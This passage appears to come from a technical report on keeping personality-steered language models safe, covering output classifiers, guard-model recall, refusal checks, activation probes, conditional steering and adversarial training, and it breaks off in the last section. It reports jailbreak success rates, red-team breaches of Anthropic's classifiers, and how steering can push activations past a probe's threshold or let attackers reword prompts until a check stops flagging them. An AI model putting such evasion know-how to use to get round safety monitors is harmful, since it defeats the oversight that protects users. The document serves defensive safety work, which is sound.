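Developers usually build a classifier by fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one. The researchers started with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the harmless list includes high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote questions for each category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals, then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them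 and adding known jailbreaks. They also mixed in ordinary harmless text so that the classifier would learn what to let through.

A classifier can score the whole answer once it is finished, or it can score each token as the model writes it. Scoring each token suits chat services, where users expect to see text appear immediately. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the full answer would turn out to be harmful:

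loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ cross-entropy(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. The cross-entropy penalty grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The next-token term continues to train the classifier on ordinary language modelling, and λ sets that term's weight.

During training, pₜ starts as the classifier's score at token t and gradually shifts, over the first three quarters of training, to the highest score up to that token. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one score above the threshold ends the answer. If the scores run 0.02, 0.10, 0.70, 0.40 and the threshold is 0.5, the service stops at the third token.

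When the classifier stops an answer partway, the user has already read everything before the stop. The software around the classifier can also fail. During Anthropic's tests, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Lyu and colleagues showed that a harmful passage can begin in the middle of an apparent refusal, so the classifier has to keep checking until the answer ends.

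The threshold determines how much harm the classifier catches and how many harmless answers it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one on prompts and one on answers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

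### How much recall restores the baseline

Let r be the filter's recall. If the steered model gives harmful answers to a share A₁ of harmful requests, the share that still reaches users is A₁ × (1 − r). Setting this equal to the unsteered rate A₀ gives the recall needed to return to the baseline:

r = 1 − A₀ / A₁

The table applies this to attack success rates reported earlier. All figures are percentages.

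| Steered model | Unsteered | Steered | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of 24 personas | 3.3 | 61.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Conscientious Cooperator | 3.3 | 81.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Competitive Achiever | 2.8 | 44.5 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "inventive" | 25.3 | 29.8 | 15.1 |

The model in the last row already answered a quarter of the harmful requests without steering, a rate few developers would accept, so a filter would need only 15% recall to return it to that baseline.

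The filter needs less recall when steering is weaker. Li, Yang and colleagues steered five personas at several strengths on Llama. At α = 0.25, mean attack success across the five was 11.3%, so the filter would need a recall of about 71%.

The target is also lenient, because it compares a filtered steered model with an unfiltered baseline. A developer who would have filtered the unsteered model anyway should compare the two models with the same filter on each. If the filter has equal recall on both, it reduces both rates of harmful answers by the same proportion. The absolute numbers may then be small, but the average steered persona on Llama would still deliver about 19 times as many harmful answers as the unsteered model.

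The formula holds only if the classifier's recall stays constant whatever the steered model writes and whoever is asking. That condition fails when attackers adapt, because they can keep changing their requests until a harmful answer gets past the classifier.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-known results from Sharma and colleagues come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get answers to all ten test questions. Nobody found one that gave even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

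The second system covered only chemical weapons and was far more practical. The guarded model refused over 95% of a large set of automated jailbreaks held out from training, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. The refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. No human attackers tried to break this version.

The classifiers cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, so they stopped at least 94% of the harmful answers that the model's own training let through. That is almost the 94.7% needed for the average persona in a steered Llama. But this result took two classifiers, one of which blocks prompts before the model answers. On a sample of attacks from the prototype's human testing, the prompt classifier alone reduced the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

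*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next versions. Anthropic replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. To save computing, it then put a smaller classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the version that uses the least computing, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations.

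Paid testers attacked each version to try to get answers to eight target questions. The table counts serious breaches, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
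| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer systems look better than the older one, but one, two and five breaches are too few to show which of them is the most robust. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The cost column is relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they protect. If those classifiers added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 study, the two-stage system would add about 7% and the version with the probe less than 1%.

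Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate from a month-long trial in which their system scored live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. These low rates show that a narrow filter can run on a frontier company's traffic while blocking very little of it.

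The version that uses the least compute is risky for a steered model, because a personality vector changes the activations that the probe reads. The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, which made up about 5.5% of traffic in the trial. The version with two separate models uses about eight times as much compute but avoids this problem, since it reads only text.

Coverage is a larger obstacle because Anthropic built these classifiers for weapons-related content. A filter for a steered Llama that writes malware or defends plagiarism would have to cover a much wider range of content.

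### What open guard models catch

Several companies release general-purpose classifiers, often called guard models, that anyone can download. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 classifiers and general-purpose language models from 17 developers. None of the three works for a company that sells guard models. Their test of output filtering used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless prompt-answer pairs. An uncensored model wrote the answers, and another rewrote them to remove quirks of style that might help a classifier from the first model's family.

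*RealGuard* (2026) reports much lower recall for some of the same guard models on public benchmarks. The table compares the two sets of results. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as harmful and its loose mode as safe. The last column shows how much of the 61.8% average attack success on steered Llama would remain if the guard model's recall on Llama's answers matched its recall on the test. All figures are percentages.

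| Test | Classifier | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Remaining attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLS-O | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 95.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| BELLS-O | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 88.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| BELLS-O | Llama Guard 4 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| BELLS-O | ShieldGemma-2B | 18.0 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| Public benchmarks | Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 82.4 | about 15 | 10.9 |
| Public benchmarks | Llama Guard 3 | 53.6 | about 8 | 28.7 |
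| Public benchmarks | Llama Guard 4 | 52.5 | about 7 | 29.3 |

*RealGuard* does not report the share of harmless answers blocked, but approximate figures can be calculated from its published recall, accuracy and F1 score. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

The best guard model restores the baseline on the first test, but none comes close on the second. The test material probably explains most of the gap. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, and their rewriting step removed hedges, which made the harmful answers more blatant. The public benchmarks probably contain more ambiguous cases, and some of the apparent errors there may be disputed labels. Model size does not explain the gap, since the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard have nearly identical F1 scores on the public benchmarks.

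Some steered models give more blatantly unsafe answers than others. Li, Yang and colleagues found that 56% of the unsafe answers from steered Llama complied without hedging, while 99% of those from steered Gemma carried a disclaimer. Llama's unsafe answers should therefore be easier for a classifier to detect than Gemma's.

Qwen3Guard-8B has the best recall, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 94.4% to 96.9%, so 1,000 harmful answers are too few to show whether it meets a target of 94.7% or 96.0%. ShieldGemma-2B misses four harmful answers in five, so it should not be used as the only judge, although ShieldGemma seemed to be a useful second judge because it disagreed with Llama Guard 3 fairly often in *Persona Non Grata*.

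Averages also hide categories in which a classifier performs poorly. The next table matches each area in which steered Llama gave harmful answers with the nearest BELLS-O category. It shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before filtering and the percentage that would still succeed afterwards.

| Area on steered Llama | Before filtering | After Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | After Llama Guard 4 |
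|---|---|---|---|
| Code and cybersecurity | 86.2 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Violence | 77.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Misinformation | 70.7 | 7.1 | 33.2 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 48.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Ethics and manipulation | 31.2 | 3.1 | 14.7 |

The BELLS-O categories match only loosely, because each has 100 examples and "harmful manipulation" has to cover two areas. Still, guard models catch weapons and malware far more reliably than deception, and the difference is clear enough to act on. The hardest category was academic dishonesty, plagiarism and spam, where the steered Llama's cheerful guide to plagiarism would fall. Llama Guard 4 caught 43% in that category and Qwen3Guard-8B caught 84%.

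Cost is rarely a reason to go without a guard model. Qwen3Guard-8B took 0.13 seconds per answer and cost about 9 cents per 1,000 answers, or about 1 cent when it processed many at once. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model doing the same job, caught about as much but took 1.12 seconds per answer and cost 95 cents per 1,000.

### Whether a persona's style hides harm

The main argument for filtering a steered model's answers is that the steering vector cannot act on the classifier. Even if steering makes the model unable to express a refusal, as Zhong and Li concluded for their persona vector, the classifier can still recognise its answer as harmful. A persona's voice might make harmful answers harder to recognise, but the evidence for this is indirect.

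While building BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues found that a small Mistral model scored about 97% at spotting harmful prompts. This was suspiciously high, because another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. They had 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts reworded, and the model's score fell to 94%, which implies a drop of roughly nine percentage points on the reworded prompts. Wording alone can therefore affect a classifier, but no other model's score moved materially, which suggests that most classifiers can cope with a plain paraphrase.

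More drastic changes of form reduce classifiers' accuracy further. Waibl and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on requests disguised with devices such as role-play, false authority and odd formatting. Compared with plain prompts, the Mistral model's recall fell from 92.9% to 74.4%, and the share of harmless requests it flagged rose from 1.7% to 29.3%. GPT-5.2 caught about as much as before, but its false positives rose from 0.3% to 15.9%. The test used deliberately confusing prompts rather than answers, and a persona's voice is probably a milder change. Still, the results suggest that developers should watch for false alarms as much as for missed harm, particularly with a hostile or melodramatic character.

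Classifiers may also be weaker on informal conversation. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that the best model for pre-screening messages between players on the gaming platform caught 72.4% of the harmful ones. The same recall on steered Llama would leave attack success at about 17%. The comparison is rough, since people wrote these messages and much of the harm, such as grooming, built up over several of them. A filter that reads a companion chatbot's replies one at a time could also miss a pattern across the conversation.

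To measure how style affects the classifier, a developer can take a few hundred harmful answers that people have labelled and have a model rewrite each in the persona's voice without changing its content. The developer can then compare the classifier's recall on the original and rewritten versions. Repeating the test with harmless answers shows whether the voice triggers false alarms. Rewritten answers only approximate the steered model's, so the developer should also run the classifier on real answers from that model.

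### Harms that a text filter cannot see

Guard models look for recognisable kinds of harmful content. Waibl and colleagues say such systems classify intent and content type but do not check facts. None of their 11 categories covers flattery or careless advice.

Suppose someone asks a careless chatbot whether they can take paracetamol with their cold medicine, and it answers yes without mentioning that many cold medicines already contain paracetamol. The question is innocent, and nothing in the polite answer resembles an attempt to cause harm. A model steered toward agreeableness might also praise a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed drug. A filter might catch the worst of these answers, but only if its training covered them.

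Much of the harm from some personalities may come from answers to ordinary questions, which output classifiers do not flag. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, steering made the model far more careless but raised attack success by only 3.8 points. Attack success rates do not measure answers to ordinary questions, where most of the added carelessness would show up.

Some guard models let the developer define what counts as harmful, so a developer could write a rule against endorsing a user's false claims. *TRACE* (2026) lists NemotronGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as accepting custom risk categories, and Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as not accepting them. gpt-oss-safeguard requires a custom policy because it has no default, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply one to test it.

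Such a rule needs its own test, because small changes in instructions can have large effects. When Waibl and colleagues gave general-purpose models longer instructions for spotting harmful prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. A rule also cannot supply knowledge the classifier lacks, such as the correct dose it needs to recognise a wrong one. For careless advice, it makes more sense to test the steered model's factual accuracy before release and to lower the steering strength if accuracy falls.

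### Setting the threshold

A classifier threshold chosen on ordinary traffic may block a different share of answers once the model has a persona. The developer should therefore decide how many harmless answers it is acceptable to block, then set the threshold using harmless answers from the steered model.

Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The steered model answers 62 of the harmful requests, and a filter with 95% recall blocks 59 of those answers. If the filter also blocks 0.5% of the harmless answers, it blocks about 500 of them, so roughly nine in ten blocked answers are harmless. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.05%, it would block about 50 harmless answers.

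A small test cannot distinguish these cases. Qwen3Guard-8B blocked none of the 300 harmless answers in BELLS-O, but the confidence interval extends to 1.3%, or about 1,300 blocked answers a day in this example. To measure rates well below 1%, a developer needs thousands of harmless answers, including some on sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their false positives rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

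### Blocking an answer or trying again

When the filter flags an answer, the service can show a refusal or ask the model for another answer. Retrying seems better for users whose harmless answers were blocked. But if the model is still being steered, retrying can make the filter much less effective, because each new attempt is another chance for a harmful answer to get past it.

Suppose the service keeps trying until an answer passes the filter. If the attempts are independent, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer is

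A₁(1 − r) / (1 − A₁r)

For the Conscientious Cooperator on Llama, with A₁ = 0.818 and r = 0.96, a filter that simply blocks lets through 3.3%. Allowing a single retry raises this to 5.8%, and allowing unlimited retries raises it to about 15%.

It is better to retry with steering switched off. The unsteered Llama gives harmful answers to only 3.3% of harmful requests, and the filter can check its answer too. If the flagged answer was harmless, the user gets a useful reply in the model's ordinary voice. However, the user waits longer and the model breaks character. The service also has to hold back each answer until the check is complete, since it cannot replace text that the user has already read. Where immediate streaming matters more, the practical choice is to stop and show a refusal.

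### Retraining on steered answers

If the classifier's recall drops on answers in the persona's voice, the developer can retrain it with answers from the steered model. Sharma and colleagues vary their training examples through translation and paraphrase, and persona style can easily be added as another variation. They found that their classifiers generally improved with more training data and more kinds of variation. They did not try personas, so the benefit for steered models is a reasonable guess.

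The training set needs both harmful and harmless answers in the persona's voice. If nearly all the theatrical examples are harmful, the classifier can learn to treat theatrical writing as a sign of harm, which would make the personality unusable. People or an unrelated classifier should label the examples, to avoid the circular grading described earlier.

The developer should also keep at least one persona out of training and test the filter on it. A service that changes its blend of traits between replies will produce personas that are not in any training set, and recall on the held-out persona is the best available estimate of how the filter will handle them.

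## Checking whether the model should have refused

An output classifier has to recognise harm in text that the steered model has already written. A refusal check is instead meant to recover a refusal that steering suppressed. A service can check whether an unsteered copy of the model refuses, or it can look for signs of harm in the activations and then refuse or switch the personality off. The methods below were developed to increase refusals of harmful requests or reduce false refusals, not to repair personality steering. None was tested on a personality-steered model, so applying the results here is an inference.

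### Asking an unsteered copy first

The unsteered copy uses the same weights with α set to 0, so the service does not need a second model. The check has four steps:

1. Run the prompt with steering off and write the first few tokens of a reply.
2. Decide whether those tokens begin a refusal.
3. If they do, finish the unsteered reply and send it to the user.
4. If they do not, discard them and let the steered model answer.

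The first few tokens of a reply are usually enough to detect a refusal, because safety training mostly changes those tokens. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, stored four tokens of each unsteered reply and considered that enough to catch signs of refusal.

The steered model then answers only the requests that the unsteered copy does not refuse, which limits the harm. In Zhong and Li's experiment, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.4% of harmful prompts, so at most 2.6% could get a harmful answer after the check. Without the check, the persona-steered model gave harmful answers to 42.2% of them.

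The limit is much weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, which refused only 69.0% of the prompts when unsteered. Another 25.9% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and the check would pass those prompts to the steered model. The persona-steered Qwen gave harmful answers to 30.0% of all prompts. All of these could be among the 31.0% that the unsteered copy did not refuse, in which case the check would stop none of the harm. The same problem could affect models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI trains to give safe partial answers where older models would refuse.

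The check also has the unsteered model's weaknesses under attack and its false refusals. In Li and Kasneci's tests, the average attack success rate against unsteered Qwen2.5-7B was 24.5%. Xiong and colleagues found that unsteered Gemma-7B-it refused 18% of harmless requests, compared with 1% after steering toward compliance. The check would bring the rate back to 18%, which would defeat the purpose of a compliance vector. A personality vector isn't meant to reduce refusals, so the check would only restore the false refusal rate the model had before steering.

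To save time, the service can run both copies at once and hold back the steered text until it has checked the unsteered opening. At 40 tokens per second, a typical speed for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, four tokens take a tenth of a second and twenty take half a second. The copies can also share computation. A vector added after layer 20 of 32 leaves the first 20 layers unchanged, so only the last 12 need to process the prompt twice.

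Developers should test the check with the same batching they will use in deployment. Zhong and Li found that steered models gave systematically different results when processing several padded prompts together than when processing one at a time.

### Recognising a refusal

Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. Zhong and Li searched the first 500 characters of each answer for patterns such as "I can't", "I apologize" and "not appropriate". This method takes almost no compute, but it misses some refusals and mistakes some other answers for refusals.

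String matching can mistake an answer for a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical reply that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then offers advice. A model can also apologise, warn the user and give the harmful instructions anyway. In a safety test, counting that reply as a refusal hides the harm. In a live service, string matching might let it through to the user, so an output classifier should still check every reply.

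String matching also misses real refusals. The original pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) missed "I can't" when the output had a curly apostrophe. A personality creates a harder problem, because a character can refuse in its own words. A pirate who replies "Ye'll get no such map from me" has refused without using a stock phrase. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of role-playing models, uses a rubric that counts any clear statement of unwillingness as a refusal, but does not count sarcasm, mockery or criticism in a character's voice on its own.

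One of Zhong and Li's results shows how much the choice of detector can matter. They added the refusal direction to Llama at layer 14 and the persona vector at layer 20. The phrase search found refusals in only 2.6% of the answers, and Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.1% unsafe. Yet a GPT-4o judge found almost no harmful information in them, scoring leakage at an average of 0.01 out of 3. The answers may have been nonsense, or refusals in words the search did not cover. If they were refusals, adding the refusal direction early worked better than Zhong and Li thought.

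Even on ordinary models, phrase searches are only moderately accurate. The phrase search in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) matched the majority judgement of human labellers 80% of the time and counted more refusals than they did.

These problems are smaller when the detector reads an unsteered copy's output, because that copy refuses in the model's ordinary voice and usually opens with a stock phrase. Four tokens are still too few to tell "I'm sorry, but I can't" from "I'm sorry to hear", so checking about twenty would be safer.

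A small trained classifier is another option. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, reports that one such classifier detected refusals with 96.5% accuracy in 47 milliseconds. When the language model judged its own replies, it had 76.7% accuracy, took 321 milliseconds and missed half of the refusals. A classifier that saw only the prompt predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.932 in 58 milliseconds. A service could use this kind of classifier instead of the unsteered copy, but would need to retrain it for each model.

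### Reading harmfulness from activations

A probe uses the model's activations to estimate how harmful a prompt is before the model replies. To build one, a developer records activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then finds a direction w that separates the two groups. The probe flags a prompt when its score, w · h, is above a threshold, where h is the prompt's activation vector. Xiong and colleagues found that a linear probe of this kind separated harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy across the layers of an unsteered model.

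Steering can make the probe misclassify prompts because it shifts this score by α(w · v), as in the earlier toy model. Suppose each activation has two numbers, w = (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 2. A harmful prompt gives h = (3, 2), which scores 3.4, and a harmless one gives h = (1, 0.5), which scores 1.0. If the personality vector is v = (1, −2), then w · v = −1, so each unit of α lowers both scores by 1.

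| Prompt | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Harmless | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

At α = 2, the harmful prompt falls below the threshold, so the probe misses it. At α = −2, the probe flags the harmless prompt. If a service changes the steering strength between replies, the probe could make both errors in one conversation.

The remedy is for the probe to read the activation h before the steering vector v is added. The scores are then 3.4 and 1.0 at every steering strength. If a service steers at several layers, the probe has to read before the first of them. During the answer, the layers before that point still process the steered model's words, but the vector does not directly change their activations. If these early layers do not separate harmful from harmless prompts well enough, the service can run the model without steering and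 have the probe read a later layer.

A developer could also move the threshold by α(w · v), which in this example lowers it from 2 to 0 at α = 2. This correction is exact only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers transform the activations differently for each prompt, so the shift varies between prompts.

### Evidence that steering moves harmful prompts

Xiong and colleagues looked for this shift in real models. They plotted activations from layer 30 in two dimensions and drew a straight line between the harmful and harmless prompts. Steering toward compliance moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and steering toward JSON formatting, which has nothing to do with safety, moved 58.2%.

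These percentages are weak evidence because they come from a t-SNE plot. t-SNE reduces thousands of dimensions to two, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. It does not preserve distances between groups, and each point's position depends on which other points are in the plot. A line across the plot therefore does not correspond to a fixed boundary in the activations, and it plays no part in whether the model refuses.

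The crossings also do not match behaviour closely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 38.5% of harmful requests when steered toward compliance, while JSON-steered Llama-2-7B-Chat answered only 11.5%. A better test would train a probe on unsteered activations, keep it fixed, and count how many harmful prompts cross its threshold under steering. It would also use random vectors of the same length as a control and check whether the model answers the prompts that cross.

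A second possible problem is that steered activations are unlike any the probe was trained on. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. The theorem holds even for a tiny steering strength that would barely change a probe's score, so it does not show that probes fail. But it is a good reason to test a probe on steered activations if the probe has to use activations from after the steered layer.

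### SCANS and the cost of a small shift

*SCANS* (Safety-Conscious Activation Steering), by Cao, Yang and Zhao, uses a more elaborate activation check to reduce false refusals of questions such as how to "kill the lights" in a room. The method appends an agreeable word such as "Sure" to the prompt, measures how the activations change, and compares that change with the average change on known harmful prompts. If the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold, SCANS subtracts the refusal direction in the middle layers. Otherwise, it adds the refusal direction.

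XSTest is a set of questions with alarming wording, some harmless and some harmful. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SCANS cut refusals of the harmless questions from 58.0% to 9.2%, but refusals of the harmful ones also fell, from 100% to 93.5%. Refusals on AdvBench stayed above 99%. SCANS slowed text generation by only about 2%, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.2% to 40.5%. Llama-2-13B-Chat lost less than one point on MMLU.

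The threshold had a large effect on XSTest refusals, given here in per cent.

| Threshold | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 71.0 |
| 0.75 | 9.2 | 93.5 |
| 0.70 | 33.2 | 99.5 |
| 0.65 | 46.0 | 99.5 |
| 0.60 | 65.2 | 100.0 |

This table also shows how easily a personality vector could disrupt the check. If steering lowered every similarity score by 0.05, the effect would be the same as raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80, and refusals of harmful questions would fall to about 71%. SCANS reads middle and late layers, some of which come after the point where a personality vector is usually added, so a steered service should run the check on an unsteered pass.

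SCANS may also fail to make the model refuse harmful prompts. It adds the refusal direction in the middle layers, and Zhong and Li could not restore refusals by adding it before the persona vector. Adding it after the persona vector, at layers 22 and 24, raised Llama's refusal rate only to 65.5%. Switching the personality off removes the persona vector, so the refusal direction doesn't have to counteract it.

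### Switching the personality off for harmful prompts

Conditional steering applies a vector only when the prompt's activations meet a condition. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used it on models that refused too rarely. They computed a condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless ones. For each new prompt, they measured how similar the activations were to that vector, and added a refusal vector if the result fell on the harmful side of a threshold.

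The method greatly increased refusals of harmful prompts but barely changed refusals of harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused before and after.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Lee and colleagues also showed that reversing the comparison makes the vector apply to exactly the prompts it previously skipped. A developer can use this to keep a personality on for harmless prompts and switch it off for harmful ones:

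h' = h + gαv

Here g is 0 if the check flags the prompt and 1 otherwise. For Hermes 2 Pro, the best place to check was layer 7. Zhong and Li added their persona vectors at layer 20, as did Feng and colleagues, so a vector added there would not affect the check.

Let d be the share of harmful prompts that the check flags. If the prompts it misses are no more dangerous than the rest, the attack success rate is about

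d × A₀ + (1 − d) × A₁

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate is 3.3% without steering (A₀) and 61.8% with the average steered persona (A₁). A check that flags 90% of harmful prompts would reduce the steered rate to 9.2%, and one that flags 99% would reduce it to 3.9%. Conditional steering cannot bring the rate below the unsteered baseline, so a developer who wants a lower rate also needs an output classifier.

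False alarms do less harm with conditional steering than with a filter. A user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an ordinary answer without the personality, rather than no answer at all. The developer can therefore choose a more cautious threshold. However, an attacker can infer from a sudden change of voice that the check has flagged the prompt, and can keep rewording it until the personality returns.

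*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests increasing refusals by strengthening one feature in the model's activations, either on every prompt or only on prompts that a classifier had marked unsafe. On WildGuard prompts, the conditional version kept 73% of the extra refusals of unsafe requests that the unconditional version produced, but only 5% of the extra refusals of safe ones. It also avoided most of the damage to general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.2% with the conditional version and to 36.0% with the unconditional one.

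The condition has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. Siu and colleagues added conditions to five steering methods, which usually reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. In steering against bias, the condition applied the vector too often because bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold. The hallucination steering that left Llama-3.1-8B partly jailbroken was also conditional. These conditions were meant to detect prompts where steering would help. A personality-steered model needs a condition that detects harmful requests, and that condition should be tested on the same areas of harm as the model.

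### Correcting the activations at every token

BarrierSteer checks the activations at every token and changes them when they look unsafe, so it can react if an answer becomes harmful partway through. A check that reads only the prompt cannot. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on layer-20 activations from safe and unsafe answers. Each network gives an activation h a score b(h), which should be positive if the activation is safe and negative if it is unsafe.

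When the score is negative, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change that satisfies

∇b(h) · u + γb(h) ≥ 0

Here u is the step from the previous token's activation to the new one, and ∇b(h) is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest. The number γ sets how strongly the method corrects. If b(h) = −2 and γ = 0.01, the step must raise the score by at least 0.02, to a first approximation. The method then checks the next token and, if necessary, makes another correction.

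The table shows results without and with BarrierSteer, in per cent. The adaptive attack was designed to defeat defended models.

| Model | Success of nine standard attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
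| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

The adaptive results are more informative than those on the nine standard attacks, because Tran and colleagues trained the networks on the same nine attacks, though with different harmful requests. But the adaptive results are uneven, and on Gemma they varied widely between training runs. On Qwen2-1.5B, strengthening the correction by raising γ from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model then refused 76.9% of harmless XSTest prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

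Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves general ability, and at γ = 0.01 it mostly does. The exception is Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other methods that alter activations produced almost the same drop, so the cause may be something all four methods share.

A personality vector added at or before layer 20 would change the input to BarrierSteer's networks, much as it does for a linear probe. The corrections could also weaken the personality, because they pull activations toward states learned from an unsteered model. A developer would need to train the networks on steered answers and measure trait expression with the corrections turned on.

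### Delay, compute and personality

The checks differ more in how they affect the conversation than in the resources they use. The delay for the unsteered copy assumes 20 tokens at 40 tokens per second, with both copies running at once.

| Check | Extra work | Delay | Effect on the personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered copy | Process part of the prompt again and write an opening | About 0.5 seconds per reply | Refusals come in the model's ordinary voice |
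| Probe that triggers a refusal | One small calculation per prompt | Almost none | Refusals come in a set wording |
| Conditional steering | One small calculation per prompt | Almost none | Flagged prompts get an answer without the personality |
| BarrierSteer | A small network at every token | 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token | Unmeasured |

A developer can keep refusals in character by writing a few in the persona's voice and sending one whenever the check finds that the model should have refused. This is safer than asking the steered model to write the refusal, since the model may comply with the request instead.

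For most hosted services, conditional steering with an activation check before the steered layer looks like the best first choice. It adds little delay, and users still get an answer when the check raises a false alarm. The unsteered copy is slower but useful for testing the check. The developer can run both on a sample of real and adversarial prompts and review the prompts that the unsteered copy refuses but the check does not flag. People should label these prompts, because some will be false refusals and the rest will show which kinds of harm the check misses.

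## Training the model to keep refusing under steering

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, unlike refusal checks and output classifiers. Researchers have tested it mostly against jailbreaks and against attacks that remove the refusal direction. No published study appears to have trained a model against personality vectors and then measured its refusals while steering it with them, so most of the evidence below comes from related problems.

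### The inner step and the outer step

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the change to a training example that does the most damage. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely in spite of that change:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ, δᵢ, yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is a refusal and δᵢ is the change. The loss L is high when the model gives the refusal a low probability. The limit ε keeps the change small, since a large enough change would stop any model from working.

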